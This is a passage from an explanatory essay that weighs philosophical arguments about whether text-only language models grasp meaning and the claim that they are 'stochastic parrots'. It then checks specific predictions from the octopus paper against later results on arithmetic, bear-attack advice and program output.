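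| Messages that mention both words | Matchings that fit |
|---|---|
| 10 for every pair | 24 |
| 30 for ka–lo and mi–nu, 10 for every other pair | 8 |
| 30 for ka–lo, 20 for mi–nu, 10 for every other pair | 4 |
| 30 for ka–lo, 20 for mi–nu, 15 for lo–mi, 10 for every other pair | 1 |

When every pair of words is equally common, swapping any two words leaves the counts unchanged. All 24 matchings fit, and more messages with the same pattern would not help. If ka and lo often occur together, and so do mi and nu, each pair must name two things that people often use together, say the knife and fork or the spoon and cup. Eight matchings remain. If people also use the knife and fork together more often than the spoon and cup, ka and lo must be the knife and fork, but either could be the knife. In the last row, people sometimes use the fork with the spoon, and lo is the word that sometimes occurs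 with mi, so lo is the fork and mi is the spoon. That leaves ka for the knife and nu for the cup.

Real vocabularies have many such irregularities. A thousand words form 499,500 pairs, so a perfect symmetry among them is unlikely. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites a system that aligned the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them, with no prior information about which words corresponded.

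But that system had two languages to compare, just as the learner had two sets of numbers, while a text-only model has only the words. Without a separate record of cutlery, the last row shows that lo has a unique place in the pattern, but not that it means "fork". The same counts could describe nuts, bolts, screws and screwdrivers. Bender and Koller's unlabelled photographs might supply the missing record.

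The permutation problem implies a limit on capability only for tasks that require linking words to something outside the text. A model that has learned the pattern will write the same sentences whether lo names a fork or a bolt, so a judge who reads only its messages cannot tell that it doesn't know which. But if someone puts the four objects on a table and asks for the lo, the model can only guess, and will be right one time in four.

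### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill object that Bender and Koller assume rather than show that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice" although they cannot point to it, and "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. Even for "postage stamp", a list of objects doesn't seem to capture the meaning. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or sell and track them entirely online, and people would still recognise them as stamps because they pay for one to have a letter delivered. According to conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning mostly from connections like these with other concepts. Most people know that force equals mass times acceleration, and the equation means something to them even though they could not say what force or mass ultimately is.

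If this is right, text is good evidence of meaning, because the concepts in people's heads shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning meaning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the Moon's movements. They also mention AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It was given no zinc ions in training, yet it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

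They go too far when they add that having the right relationships lets one determine what a word refers to. The cutlery example shows that the same relationships among words can fit two different sets of things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point with Twin Earth, an imaginary planet like ours except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different substance that looks and behaves like water. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have said all the same things about "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

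A defender of conceptual role theory can include perception and action in a concept's role, so that seeing a cat is part of what entitles someone to say "this is a cat". *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism, the related view that meaning lies in the inferences a sentence allows, needs some contact with the world. If the role includes perception, a text-only model has only part of it, as Piantadosi and Hill accept. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role and say that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Their dispute with Bender and Koller is then largely about whether having part of the role counts as having meaning.

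Conceptual role theory sets no fixed limit on a model's capability. Piantadosi and Hill argue that no one can tell which meanings a model has from its training data or design, and that researchers must instead examine how its internal states relate to one another. They still expected a text-only model to have gaps, and thought the models of 2022 were prone to errors in hypothetical reasoning because they planned less explicitly than people do.

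### Reference inherited from other speakers

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) agree that meaning requires reference but deny that referring to something requires any experience of it. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

If ants crawling through sand happened to leave a trail that looked like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," they would have said nothing. But if Luke, a logic student, reads the same sentence in a short, mistaken article and texts it to a friend, he has said something false about Peano. Kurt Gödel proved the result, so the only substantial thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Luke's word still refers to Peano because a chain of earlier uses runs from the article back to Peano. Similarly, people who cannot tell an elm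 from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm", in part because they defer to experts about which trees are elms.

The text that language models learn from has the same kind of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that it is misleading to say that models receive only form, because this history can fix what the words refer to, whether or not the model has access to it. This would also settle the cutlery example. If speakers have always used "lo" for forks, it refers to forks, even though the counts fit bolts just as well.

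The remaining question is whether a model belongs to the speech community, as Luke does and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen think the ordinary way chatbots converse is some evidence that they do, but offer no decisive argument. To the objection that a speaker must intend to refer to whatever fits their beliefs, they reply that this intention would wrongly make Luke's word refer to Gödel. But a critic could require only that the speaker intend to say something. A photocopier has no such intention, and we don't count it as a member of a speech community even when its copy of Luke's message has the right kind of history.

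Mandelkern and Linzen also separate what a word refers to from what a speaker refers to, and they defend reference only for the model's words. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with the octopus argument. When the octopus sends the word "coconut", the word may refer to coconuts even though the octopus has no idea how to find one. Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller asked whether a model can learn the relation between words and things, while their own question is only whether the model's words stand in that relation. Their view implies no limit on capability, because if a word can refer without its user having any relevant ability, we can't predict a model's performance from whether its words refer.

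### Grounding the model's internal states

To solve the vector grounding problem, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on theories in which a state represents something because of its causal and historical relations to that thing. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) survey several such theories and argue that language models meet the main conditions of each. One condition is that a state carries information about what it represents, as smoke does about fire. Another is that the state emerged through selection.

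Selection matters because it can give a state a function. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is what helped animals with hearts survive. Training also selects, since it keeps changes to a model's parameters that reduce its errors.

It is hard to say what training on text selects for. An internal state that tracks rain might reduce a model's errors by helping it predict when writers will mention umbrellas. The state's function could then be described as tracking rain, or as tracking only talk of rain. Coelho Mollo and Millière find the case for grounding strongest in models that have also learned from human feedback. They don't think adding a camera is enough, because images alone may not create the right kind of relation to the world either.

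Even if theories that make representation depend on history are right, they imply nothing about what a model can do. Two models with exactly the same parameters, one produced by training and the other by accident, would give the same answers with the same probabilities. Under such a theory, though, only the trained one could count as grounded.

### Sense without reference

For Frege, "the morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus, but different senses, because they present it in different ways. He compared this to looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon is the reference, and the image inside the telescope is the sense, which is the same for everyone who looks. The image on each observer's retina is private.

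Martin Schüle argues in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a language model's vectors resemble Frege's senses. Anyone with access to the model can inspect them, so they are not private. A word's vector depends on its context, and the vectors of the words determine how the model represents the sentence. Frege allowed that a name such as "Odysseus" can have a sense without referring to anyone, so a model's words could all have senses but no reference.

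Whether a text-only model's vectors count as senses depends largely on what a sense is for. The philosopher Michael Dummett described it as a way of determining the reference. "Odysseus" fails to refer if there was no such man, but its sense still indicates who he would have been. Forks do exist, but the vector for "fork" cannot distinguish them from anything else that would occupy the same place in the pattern, so on Dummett's reading the vectors are not senses. Schüle keeps closer to Frege's own remarks, which are vague enough to allow the comparison, and he does not claim that the vectors are exactly what Frege had in mind.

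Schüle also suggests a weakness in performance. Frege held that the reference of a whole sentence is its truth value, and that we gain knowledge by moving from what a sentence expresses to whether it is true. According to Schüle, models struggle with this part of language, since they are fluent but get facts and logic wrong. However, such errors are only loosely connected to a lack of reference. If writers tend to say what they believe, text favours many true sentences over false ones, and a model can learn that tendency without referring to anything. Schüle gives no error rate and expects models that also process images to have the same trouble as people in finding out what is true.

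### Grounding borrowed from people

Floridi and colleagues hold that language models have no grounding of their own and get by on other people's. To make this precise, they compare two ways for a person in a situation h to find something out. The person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, which leads to a set of propositions P_human(h). Or the person can write a prompt and interpret the model's output, which leads to a set P_AI(h). The model succeeds if

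P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

so that its answer conveys only what an ideal reader could have concluded from the texts. Anything else is a hallucination, even if it happens to be true. When a prompt is ambiguous, a safe answer contains only what is right under every interpretation. If somebody asks whether "the bank" is safe, for example, the answer would have to suit both a saver and a canoeist.

This is a plausible description of how a text-only model can be useful without grounding. People connected the words to the world before training, and they do so again when they read the output. The description fits the cutlery example, in which the model supplies the pattern and the reader knows what a fork is.

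The further claim that hallucinations are intrinsic to such systems does not follow so easily. Floridi and colleagues include direct experience of the world in their diagram, as something people have and models lack, but their definition of hallucination does not use it. In both cases a person works from text and does the interpreting. So the formal framework gives no reason to think a lack of experience would push a model's answers outside the human set. They could reply that a system without experience cannot process text well enough to stay inside it. But that is a claim about what a learner can infer from text, much like the premise Bender and Koller needed for their prediction, and the framework does not prove it.

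The sources of error they list don't support it much either. These include the way engineers split text into tokens and choose training data, ambiguous prompts, and randomness in picking the next word, all of which would also affect a model with a camera. Under their definition, a model that always declines to answer never hallucinates, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The framework therefore implies no definite limit on capability.

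## What does "stochastic parrot" claim, and can it be tested?

The most famous phrase in the debate comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, in which Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models were becoming too big. They discussed the energy used in training, the prejudices in web text and the harm that fluent but abusive or false output could do. They urged developers to collect no more text than they could document. Their claims about understanding fill only a few paragraphs and rely heavily on Bender and Koller's paper from the year before.

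They also adopt that paper's definition of a language model as a system that learns by predicting strings of text. This definition covers BERT and GPT-3, but also the n-gram models of earlier decades, which predict each word from the words just before it, usually five or fewer.

### What the paper says about understanding

BERT had set records on several tests meant to measure language understanding. Bender and colleagues respond that "no actual language understanding is taking place", and they give two reasons. The first is that researchers removed accidental clues from the test data and found that the systems had been relying on them. For example, if a test asks whether two sentences contradict each other, and most of the contradictory pairs happen to contain the word "not", a model can score well by looking for "not". Its score will collapse when the testers add "not" to the other pairs.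 The second reason is Bender and Koller's argument that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contain only forms.

The experiments are evidence about the systems researchers tested, so the objection doesn't apply to a later model that keeps its score when the clues are removed. The argument from form, however, applies to every text-only model, whatever its score.

The introduction adds that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". The paper gives no independent way to identify those tasks, so the claim is hard to test as a limit on what models can do. If a model later writes a working program, a critic can say that programming can be approached through form after all. Bender and colleagues allow for such surprises when they ask what anyone would have learned if a huge model managed to "cheat its way through" tests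 of understanding. That question is about how to interpret success and doesn't predict that models will fail.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" appears in a discussion of why people find these models' output meaningful. GPT-3, for example, could write a detailed and fluent biography of a Russian mercenary leader. Bender and colleagues say such text only seems coherent. People communicate by working out each other's beliefs and intentions, even when an author is absent, so they can't help doing the same with a machine. But Bender and colleagues write that the machine's text is not grounded in communicative intent, in "any model of the world" or in any model of the reader's state of mind. They conclude that a language model "haphazardly" stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilities ("stochastic" means involving chance) but "without any reference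 to meaning".

A footnote proposes testing whether a system has communicative intent by asking whether it, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. This is an odd test, because a chatbot would pass if the company running it accepted legal liability for its statements, even if none of the model's parameters changed.

Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, read the passage sympathetically, sentence by sentence, but still had trouble with parts of it. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* denies that models have communicative intent because their training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". Salvaggio notes the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people doing exactly this, but answers that the data record the surface of those exchanges and not the intent. Salvaggio found it hardest to accept the claim that the generated text isn't grounded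 in any model of the reader's state of mind, because companies now use human feedback to fit a model's output to an imagined reader.

Salvaggio grants that a language model may have a model of "its own world", built from how people talk, but not of the state of ours. On this reading, connecting it to a live timetable changes little about meaning, because the timetable reaches it as more text. A passenger will see a bigger change, because the model can now correctly report whether a train has left instead of guessing. These views can both be correct, since Salvaggio is talking about what the words mean to the machine and the passenger about what the machine can do.

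### A description or a hypothesis?

Bender told the Philadelphia public radio station WHYY, in *Artificial voices sound like us*, that "stochastic parrot" is "a way to make vivid the notion" that these systems do not understand. In a May 2026 post, she wrote that the phrase is a description, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis. She says the argument is in the octopus paper.

This is fair as an account of how the 2021 paper works, since it cites the octopus paper for its theory and adds little of its own. But a description can still be wrong, and experiments can test some parts of the parrot passage. For example, experimenters can look for a model of the world in a network's internal activity. Other parts follow from Bender and Koller's premises. If "meaning" is a relation to something outside language, and engineers trained the system only on language, then "without any reference to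 meaning" is true given those premises, and no output could show otherwise.

Bender has also made claims that sound like hypotheses. In a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College, which the student newspaper The Student Life covered in *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers. Taken literally, this is false. A system that was right only by chance would correctly answer about a quarter of four-option questions, and the chatbots of 2024 did far better on many such tests. She may have meant that nothing in the training aims at truth, so true output is a by-product. That is a reasonable claim about text prediction, but much less plausible for a chatbot whose developers have also rewarded it for accuracy.

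Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper under a pseudonym, limited its scope in a March 2026 post, *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. Mitchell applies the phrase to language models but not to the "AI systems" that companies build around them. Mitchell also says the phrase was meant to name the mistake of concluding that a machine is intelligent because its language is fluent. That inference is a bad one, since people can speak nonsense fluently, but pointing this out doesn't show that the machine lacks intelligence.

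In *on flocks* (2026), Salvaggio similarly retreats from the parrot as a description of agentic systems, in which several model-driven components work together, and prefers "stochastic flocks".

The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) is harsher and rejects the phrase "stochastic parrot" altogether. It argues that the phrase described models trained only to predict text, and that today's chatbots are a different kind of thing. The magazine's writer asked GPT-2, which has had no post-training, who was president in 1880, and it continued the sentence with invented history instead of answering. The writer concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour of current systems comes from post-training. This conclusion is too strong because GPT-2 is also tiny and old, as the writer partly admits, so the comparison can't separate the effect of post-training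 from that of size. A reader replied that every chatbot still predicts tokens and that post-training only shifts the probabilities. That is true, but it describes only the form of a model's output and doesn't explain how the model arrives at those probabilities.

Goldberg (2021), one of the researchers behind the theorem about learning from assertions, criticised the paper in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* but did not dispute that language models were parrots. He argued that none of the dangers the paper lists depends on size, and that "Smaller models are also stochastic parrots." He also thought the paper took a political side without saying so, by assuming that models should reflect the world as its authors would like it to be. His point about size matters for testing because, if small and large models are parrots for the same reason, nobody can excuse a failed prediction by saying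 that it applied only to the models of its day.

### Different claims under one name

People who call a model a stochastic parrot may mean quite different things, and different evidence bears on each.

| What the speaker may mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| It only looks up how often short runs of words occur | Good predictions after passages that never occurred in training |
| Its skills collapse on unfamiliar material | Steady scores on new kinds of problem |
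| It lacks the internal steps that make up reasoning | Finding those steps, once somebody has specified them |
| It cannot take in anything new after training | Correct use of facts that appear only in the prompt, unless the speaker requires a change in its parameters |
| Its words have no connection to things outside language | Depends on the theory of reference |
| It has no goals | Behaviour that keeps serving one end as circumstances change, unless the speaker says such ends don't count |
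| It is not answerable for what it says | A change in its social or legal standing |
| It has no conscious experience | No agreed test |

The first row is a fair description of an n-gram model but not of GPT-3. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once, from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ different passages. Its training text contained hundreds of billions of tokens, roughly 10¹¹. Almost every long passage it is given is therefore absent from the training text, and a table of how often each word had followed that exact passage would be blank. A model with a fixed window is still a Markov chain, because its next token depends only on what is in the window. But that is true however the model computes the probabilities, so it is not evidence that the model merely counts.

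Bender and colleagues knew about this difference and describe the newer models as using much longer stretches of text, but their word "haphazardly" suggests the cruder reading. Their claim is closest to the rows about connection to the world and about accountability, and they also deny that the model has any picture of the situation it describes.

Arguments go wrong when someone moves between rows without noticing. A critic who says that a model's skills are brittle, and then sees it cope with unfamiliar problems, may reply that it still can't be held responsible for its answers. That may well be true, but it was not the point in dispute. Something similar can happen within a single row. Before chatbots, a linguist could reasonably have supposed that only a creature with a social life could hold a competent conversation. Fluent chatbots are evidence against that hypothesis. If the linguist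 instead defines conversation as something that only members of a society can do, chatbots can't be evidence against the claim, because it no longer predicts anything about them.

Enthusiasts have also made the phrase's meaning less clear. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, takes this as an attempt to defuse the criticism by claiming that people work the same way. If Altman were right, being a parrot would be compatible with understanding, since people understand things. Bender answers that every age has compared the mind to its latest machinery, including hydraulics in Descartes's time and the piano in the nineteenth century. This history is a good reason not to take the computer comparison for granted, but it doesn't show that the comparison is wrong.

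### What language researchers believed in 2022

Julian Michael, who wrote the long reply to the octopus paper, later helped find out how many of his colleagues agreed with it. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. They report the answers of 327 researchers who had each co-authored at least two recent papers at the field's main venues, about 5% of those who qualified.

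In this survey, 51% of those who took a side agreed that a text-only model could understand language, given enough data and computing power. The figure rose to 67% for a model that also had access to images or other data. Only 36% accepted that text-only tests could in principle measure how well a model understands. Some respondents must therefore have thought that a model could learn to understand language from text, but that text-only tests could not measure how well it did.

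The survey left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should adopt. Many complained about this, though no more than 5% called any of these questions ill-posed. The even split may therefore reflect disagreement about what "understand" means as much as disagreement about language models.

The sample was also unrepresentative. Respondents in the United States agreed with the text-only statement far more often (61%) than those in Europe (31%), and Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's professional body. If the American share were cut to 35% and everyone's answers stayed the same, agreement would fall to roughly 45%. Respondents had most often heard of the survey through Twitter, where much of the debate took place.

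The researchers were much less divided about capability. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, although on average they had guessed that 47% would agree. Doubts about what larger models could do were therefore widespread, and many who held them did not deny that a text-only model could understand.

### Which statements count as predictions?

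A survey can show what experts believe, but not who was right. For that, one needs statements that could have turned out false, and most remarks about parrots do not qualify. A statement is worth scoring if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a date, and the date is earlier than the result that decides it.
2. It names a task whose outcome anyone can observe.
3. It follows from the argument that form alone does not give access to meaning.
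4. It is about the kind of system that somebody then tests.

The third condition excludes forecasts made on other grounds. For example, a critic might predict that models will stop improving because developers will run out of text or money. The outcome would neither support nor weaken the octopus argument.

People most often ignore the fourth. The octopus argument covers only text-only models, so a post-trained chatbot's success cannot refute it. But a claim about "LLMs such as ChatGPT" can be tested on any system of that sort. One text-only model that performs a task disproves the claim that none can, while no number of failures can prove it, because the next model might succeed.

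This condition is awkward to meet because most models that companies offer to the public have had post-training. The writer for The Argument couldn't find a convenient online service offering a model trained only to predict text, and instead had Claude install GPT-2 on a laptop.

By these standards, the 2021 paper contains hardly any predictions. Neither "no actual language understanding" nor the remark about manipulating form is tied to specific tasks that models should fail. The denial of a world model is an empirical claim about what is inside a model, though it doesn't predict a particular failure. It was made at a known date about a definite kind of system, and it becomes testable once "world model" is defined, for example as an internal representation whose structure matches the situation described and which the system uses to produce its output. Bender's remark about correct answers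 and chance can also be checked, but it doesn't follow from the octopus argument, under which a learner can still pick up a great deal about which words go together.

Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic meets all four conditions. It dates from 2020, it concerns how a model completes "Three plus five equals", they present it as a consequence of their argument, and they extend it to "any pure LM".

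### One prompt and the ability behind it

It can be unclear what would refute even a good prediction. If a text-only model completes "Three plus five equals" with "eight", it has done what Bender and Koller said it could not do. But it may still be unable to add, because there are only 100 sums of two single digits and it could have memorised them all.

Testing whether a model can add requires questions it can't answer from memory. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose two ten-digit numbers, far more than any collection of text could contain, so a tester can pick pairs at random and check the model's sums. If the model gets 100 out of 100, it is very likely to be right on at least 97% of such sums, because a model with a lower success rate would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time.

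Bender objects that claims about "capabilities" extrapolate from a finite set of test questions, and says they remain unsupported without a theory of how the system beats chance. The point about extrapolation is right, and it is why the sampling matters. Results on a hundred random sums support a conclusion about sums of the same length, but not about longer ones, let alone mathematics in general. But the demand for a theory is too strong, since doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone knew how it did so.

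Failure on a single prompt is also inconclusive. As Michael said of GPT-2, a model that continues web pages may answer incorrectly because the prompt did not call for a correct answer. A fair test uses several wordings and sets in advance how many attempts the model gets and what counts as correct. Otherwise, enthusiasts and critics can each report only the results that support their view.

Once a paper publishes a question that models get wrong, that question becomes a worse measure of a model's ability. People discuss it online, often with the right answer, and the discussion can end up in the next model's training text. Developers may also train on famous failures directly. An old prompt can therefore become easy while similar questions stay hard, so a critic's examples need separate results for the published wording and for new questions of the same kind.

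### Checking for contamination

Test questions in the training data, or close copies of them, are called contamination. A researcher with access to the data can search it for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This finds exact copies but misses paraphrases and translations, and it can wrongly flag a test question that quotes a well-known passage.

Often nobody outside the company that built a model can search its training data. Bender and colleagues noted in 2021 that GPT-3's was not openly available, and warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers gather more text than anyone can describe afterwards. Their main concerns were prejudice and privacy, but the problem is just as serious for anyone trying to tell whether a high score reflects skill or memorization. They also mention work in which researchers got models to reproduce specific information from their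 training text, and found that larger models reproduced it more readily. The models with the best scores may therefore also be the ones that have memorized the most.

Testers can check in several ways whether a model has memorized test questions, even without access to its training data. The simplest is to write new questions after the model's training cutoff. Another is to change the names, numbers or order of events in an old question. A large drop in accuracy then suggests that the model had memorized the original, provided the change didn't make the question harder, as replacing 20 with 17 in a long division would.

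Researchers can also test whether a model was trained on a whole set of questions. If the questions were published in an arbitrary order, a model that was never trained on the set should assign that order no higher probability than any other. The published order would then have a one in 100 chance of scoring higher than 99 random shuffles. If it does score higher, the model was probably trained on the file. A negative result is less informative, because the training data might have included the questions one at a time, on different web pages.

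If contamination lets a text-only model complete a published prompt from memory, its success still disproves the claim that no such model could complete that prompt. But it isn't evidence against the critics' broader claim about the ability the prompt was meant to test, which only new questions can test.

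## What became of the tests set in the octopus paper?

Bender and Koller described several tasks that a model trained only on form should fail, or where its success would count against their argument. Four of these require no images: completing a sum, advising someone who faces a bear, predicting what a Java program returns, and translating between languages without having seen any translations. They offered a few GPT-2 outputs as evidence for the first two and only arguments for the other two.

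### Arithmetic

After GPT-2 failed five times to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, Bender and Koller argued that the task was beyond "any pure LM". Final versions of conference papers were due in April 2020, only about a month before OpenAI published a counterexample, GPT-3, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Bender and Koller gave their talk on 7 July, after that paper had come out.

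GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text, so it was the kind of system the octopus paper was about. OpenAI's researchers gave it 2,000 random problems of each type, worded like "What is 48 plus 76?" and preceded by some solved examples. Only exactly correct answers counted.

| Type of problem | Number of possible problems | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 10,000 | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 10,000 | 98.9% |
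| Three-digit addition | 1 million | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 1 million | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition or subtraction | 100 million each | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition or subtraction | 10 billion each | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 10,000 | 29.2% |
| Three one-digit numbers, as in 6+(4×8) | 9,000 | 21.3% |

The two-digit problems used numbers from 0 to 99, so about 20 of the 2,000 additions would have involved two one-digit numbers, like three and five, and GPT-3 got all of them right. The solved examples gave it some help that GPT-2 did not have. Without examples, GPT-3 did worse, but still much better than any of the smaller models OpenAI tested with examples. The next largest model, with 13 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, solved about half of the two-digit problems with examples.

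GPT-3 could have memorised the two-digit sums, since there are only 10,000 of them. To check the three-digit problems, the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 additions, written with a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. A similar search found 2 of 2,000 subtractions. These searches would miss a problem laid out in a table or worded differently, so the true numbers may be higher. But GPT-3 did better on subtraction, where the search found fewer matches, and one would not expect that if it had memorised the answers. Its mistakes also looked like failed calculations. It often failed to carry a 1, an error that gives 513 instead of 623 when adding 348 and 275.

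Other results suggest that memory played some part. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of experiments on language models, reports that GPT-3 was poor at adding large numbers but could add ones that people often write, such as 12345678 + 87654321. Models generally did better at arithmetic when the numbers were common in text. A person who had mastered column addition would find this sum easier than other eight-digit sums only because it needs no carrying.

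GPT-3 struggled with long numbers partly because of the way engineers split text into tokens. Its tokens could break one five-digit number after the second digit and another after the third, which made it hard to line up units with units and tens with tens. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen reports in *GPT 3*, a page of experiments with the model, that writing numbers with commas greatly improved its arithmetic. A comma adds no information about what numbers are, so a lack of meaning cannot have been the only cause of the earlier failures.

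GPT-2 itself could learn addition with further training. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further on arithmetic problems in which each number was broken into its digits. It became accurate at adding and subtracting unfamiliar four- and five-digit numbers, where GPT-3 had done badly, though multiplication remained difficult. The original GPT-2 never had this targeted training, but the added training material was still only strings of characters. GPT-2's wrong answers in 2020 were therefore due to what it had read and how the numbers were written, not to a limit on what such a network can learn from form.

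In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from 2020, Gwern argues that predicting text can teach a model to add because calculating sums eventually becomes more efficient than memorising them. At first, memorising is more efficient, since a network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method for addition would take up. But a large enough collection of text contains far too many sums to store, so a network that keeps memorising either grows too big or predicts badly. The numbers in the table make this plausible. A complete list of five-digit additions would have 10 billion entries, whereas the schoolbook method needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying.

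Later studies of the internals of text-only models support part of this account. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested four models that had received no special training in arithmetic and no instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Two versions of Llama 3 got every simple addition and subtraction problem right, and OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 got at least 98.5% right. The study also found that the models process digits in different positions, such as the units and the tens, through separate internal pathways. This is surprising in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, which receive a number like 147 as a single token. Their input doesn't separate the digits, so they must have learned the digit-by-digit method in training.

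That doesn't mean every such model has learned addition the way a child does. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examined a smaller model, Gemma-2-2b, on sums of numbers with up to nine digits. The researchers had expected a model that adds well to have learned general rules, but found that this one had not. A model may use a method that works for short numbers and a less reliable one for longer numbers, and a high score on two-digit sums would not reveal the difference.

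The prediction as Bender and Koller worded it is still plainly wrong. It was also a poor example, because adding numerals is one of the few things people do that can be reduced to rules about shapes. Anyone who follows the rules for columns and carrying will write the right digits, whether or not they know that "8" can stand for eight coconuts. The prediction's failure is therefore no evidence that GPT-3 knew what numbers are. It does show that Bender and Koller misjudged which tasks their argument ruled out, and in this case their mistake applied to every future model.

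### The bear

All five GPT-2 completions that Bender and Koller printed gave useless advice about the bear, but five outputs are weak evidence that a model can't do something. If GPT-2 gave good advice one time in three, all five completions would still fail in about 13% of such trials. If it gave good advice one time in ten, all five would fail in 59%. As Gwern writes in a heading of *GPT 3*, "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". A bad prompt can hide an ability, and the page gives several cases where a better prompt revealed one.

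But this principle needs a limit. If a tester may try any number of prompts and keep the best result, no failure counts against the model, and the result partly reflects the tester's own judgement. Gwern read three to five of GPT-3's poems for each one worth showing. That is reasonable for an anthology, but the islander chased by a bear cannot read five replies and choose the sensible one. A model that is right once in five attempts has some useful ability but is still a bad source of emergency advice.

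In *Can ChatGPT Save Your Life in the Wilderness*, the technology website MakeUseOf asked ChatGPT how to fight off a bear. ChatGPT replied with a list that began with staying calm and not running. Only the sixth and seventh points dealt with an actual attack. They advised playing dead and, if that failed, fighting back with any available object and aiming for the face. MakeUseOf gave the answer three out of ten because so little of it was about fighting. Still, the answer included the advice the islander needed, which was to hit the bear in the face with the sticks.

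It is also standard advice. The US National Park Service tells people attacked by a black bear to fight back with whatever they have and concentrate on the face and muzzle, and many hiking sites repeat this, so ChatGPT may have been paraphrasing published advice. The octopus had no such advice to paraphrase, because it had only the messages between two islanders who had presumably never discussed bear attacks. ChatGPT's developers had also trained it on human ratings, so it is not the text-only model that the octopus stood for.

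The bear example was supposed to require a speaker to connect "bear" and "stick" with the things themselves and to work out something new from their properties. Useful advice does not show that ability if it is available ready-made. A test of the ability would need a predicament that no leaflet covers, such as a person on a jetty with a wet sail, two oars and a bucket of fish. Experienced rangers could then rate a model's suggestions alongside those of ordinary people, without knowing which were which. A very good score would show that text alone had taught the model enough about oars to choose the right words, but it would leave open whether the model could recognise an oar.

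The bear test is therefore less conclusive than the arithmetic test. Bender and Koller were right about GPT-2's five answers. But their expectation that a learner without meaning would be stuck looks doubtful for familiar emergencies, and the published example is not enough to determine what happens in unfamiliar ones.

### Running Java programs

For a while, results seemed to support Bender and Koller's claim that a model trained only on code could not predict a program's output. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google tested models with up to 137 billion parameters. The models could write short Python programs from a description, but even the best were generally unable to predict a program's output for a given input, even after extra training on predicting outputs.

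CRUXEval, published by Gu, Rozière and colleagues in January 2024, is a test built from 800 short Python functions. In one half of the test, the model gets a function and an input and has to give the exact output. For example, a function might remove every "a" from a word, capitalize the remaining letters and append the length of the original word. For "banana", the answer is BNN6. That string is unlikely to appear next to that function anywhere on the web, so the model has to follow the steps.

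GPT-4 got 81% of the outputs right when it wrote out its reasoning first, but it had been through post-training. Code Llama 34B, which got 46%, is closer to what Bender and Koller had in mind because it learned by predicting code and other text. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek had reported about 70% for DeepSeek-V3 before its post-training. A model is very unlikely to guess an arbitrary string or list correctly, so these scores reflect a real ability, although an incomplete one. Contamination may have raised DeepSeek-V3's score, since the test had been public for most of a year. CRUXEval's functions are also short and rather typical, because Code Llama wrote them.

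None of these models was in the position the thought experiment describes. Their training text included tutorials that show programs with their output, forum posts asking why a function returned the wrong value, and manuals that explain each command in English. The tests were in Python, but the same kinds of material exist for Java. Bender and Koller had excluded all sample inputs and outputs, so their original claim remains untested. A fair trial would require removing the comments, tests and stored results from a very large collection of code, training a model on what was left, and having it predict outputs.

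The octopus paper might still be right about a model trained on code with every trace of its behaviour removed. Only indirect signs, such as the names programmers choose and the order in which they do things, would then indicate whether "+" adds or subtracts. This strict condition makes the claim plausible but also unimportant, because nobody trains models on such code.

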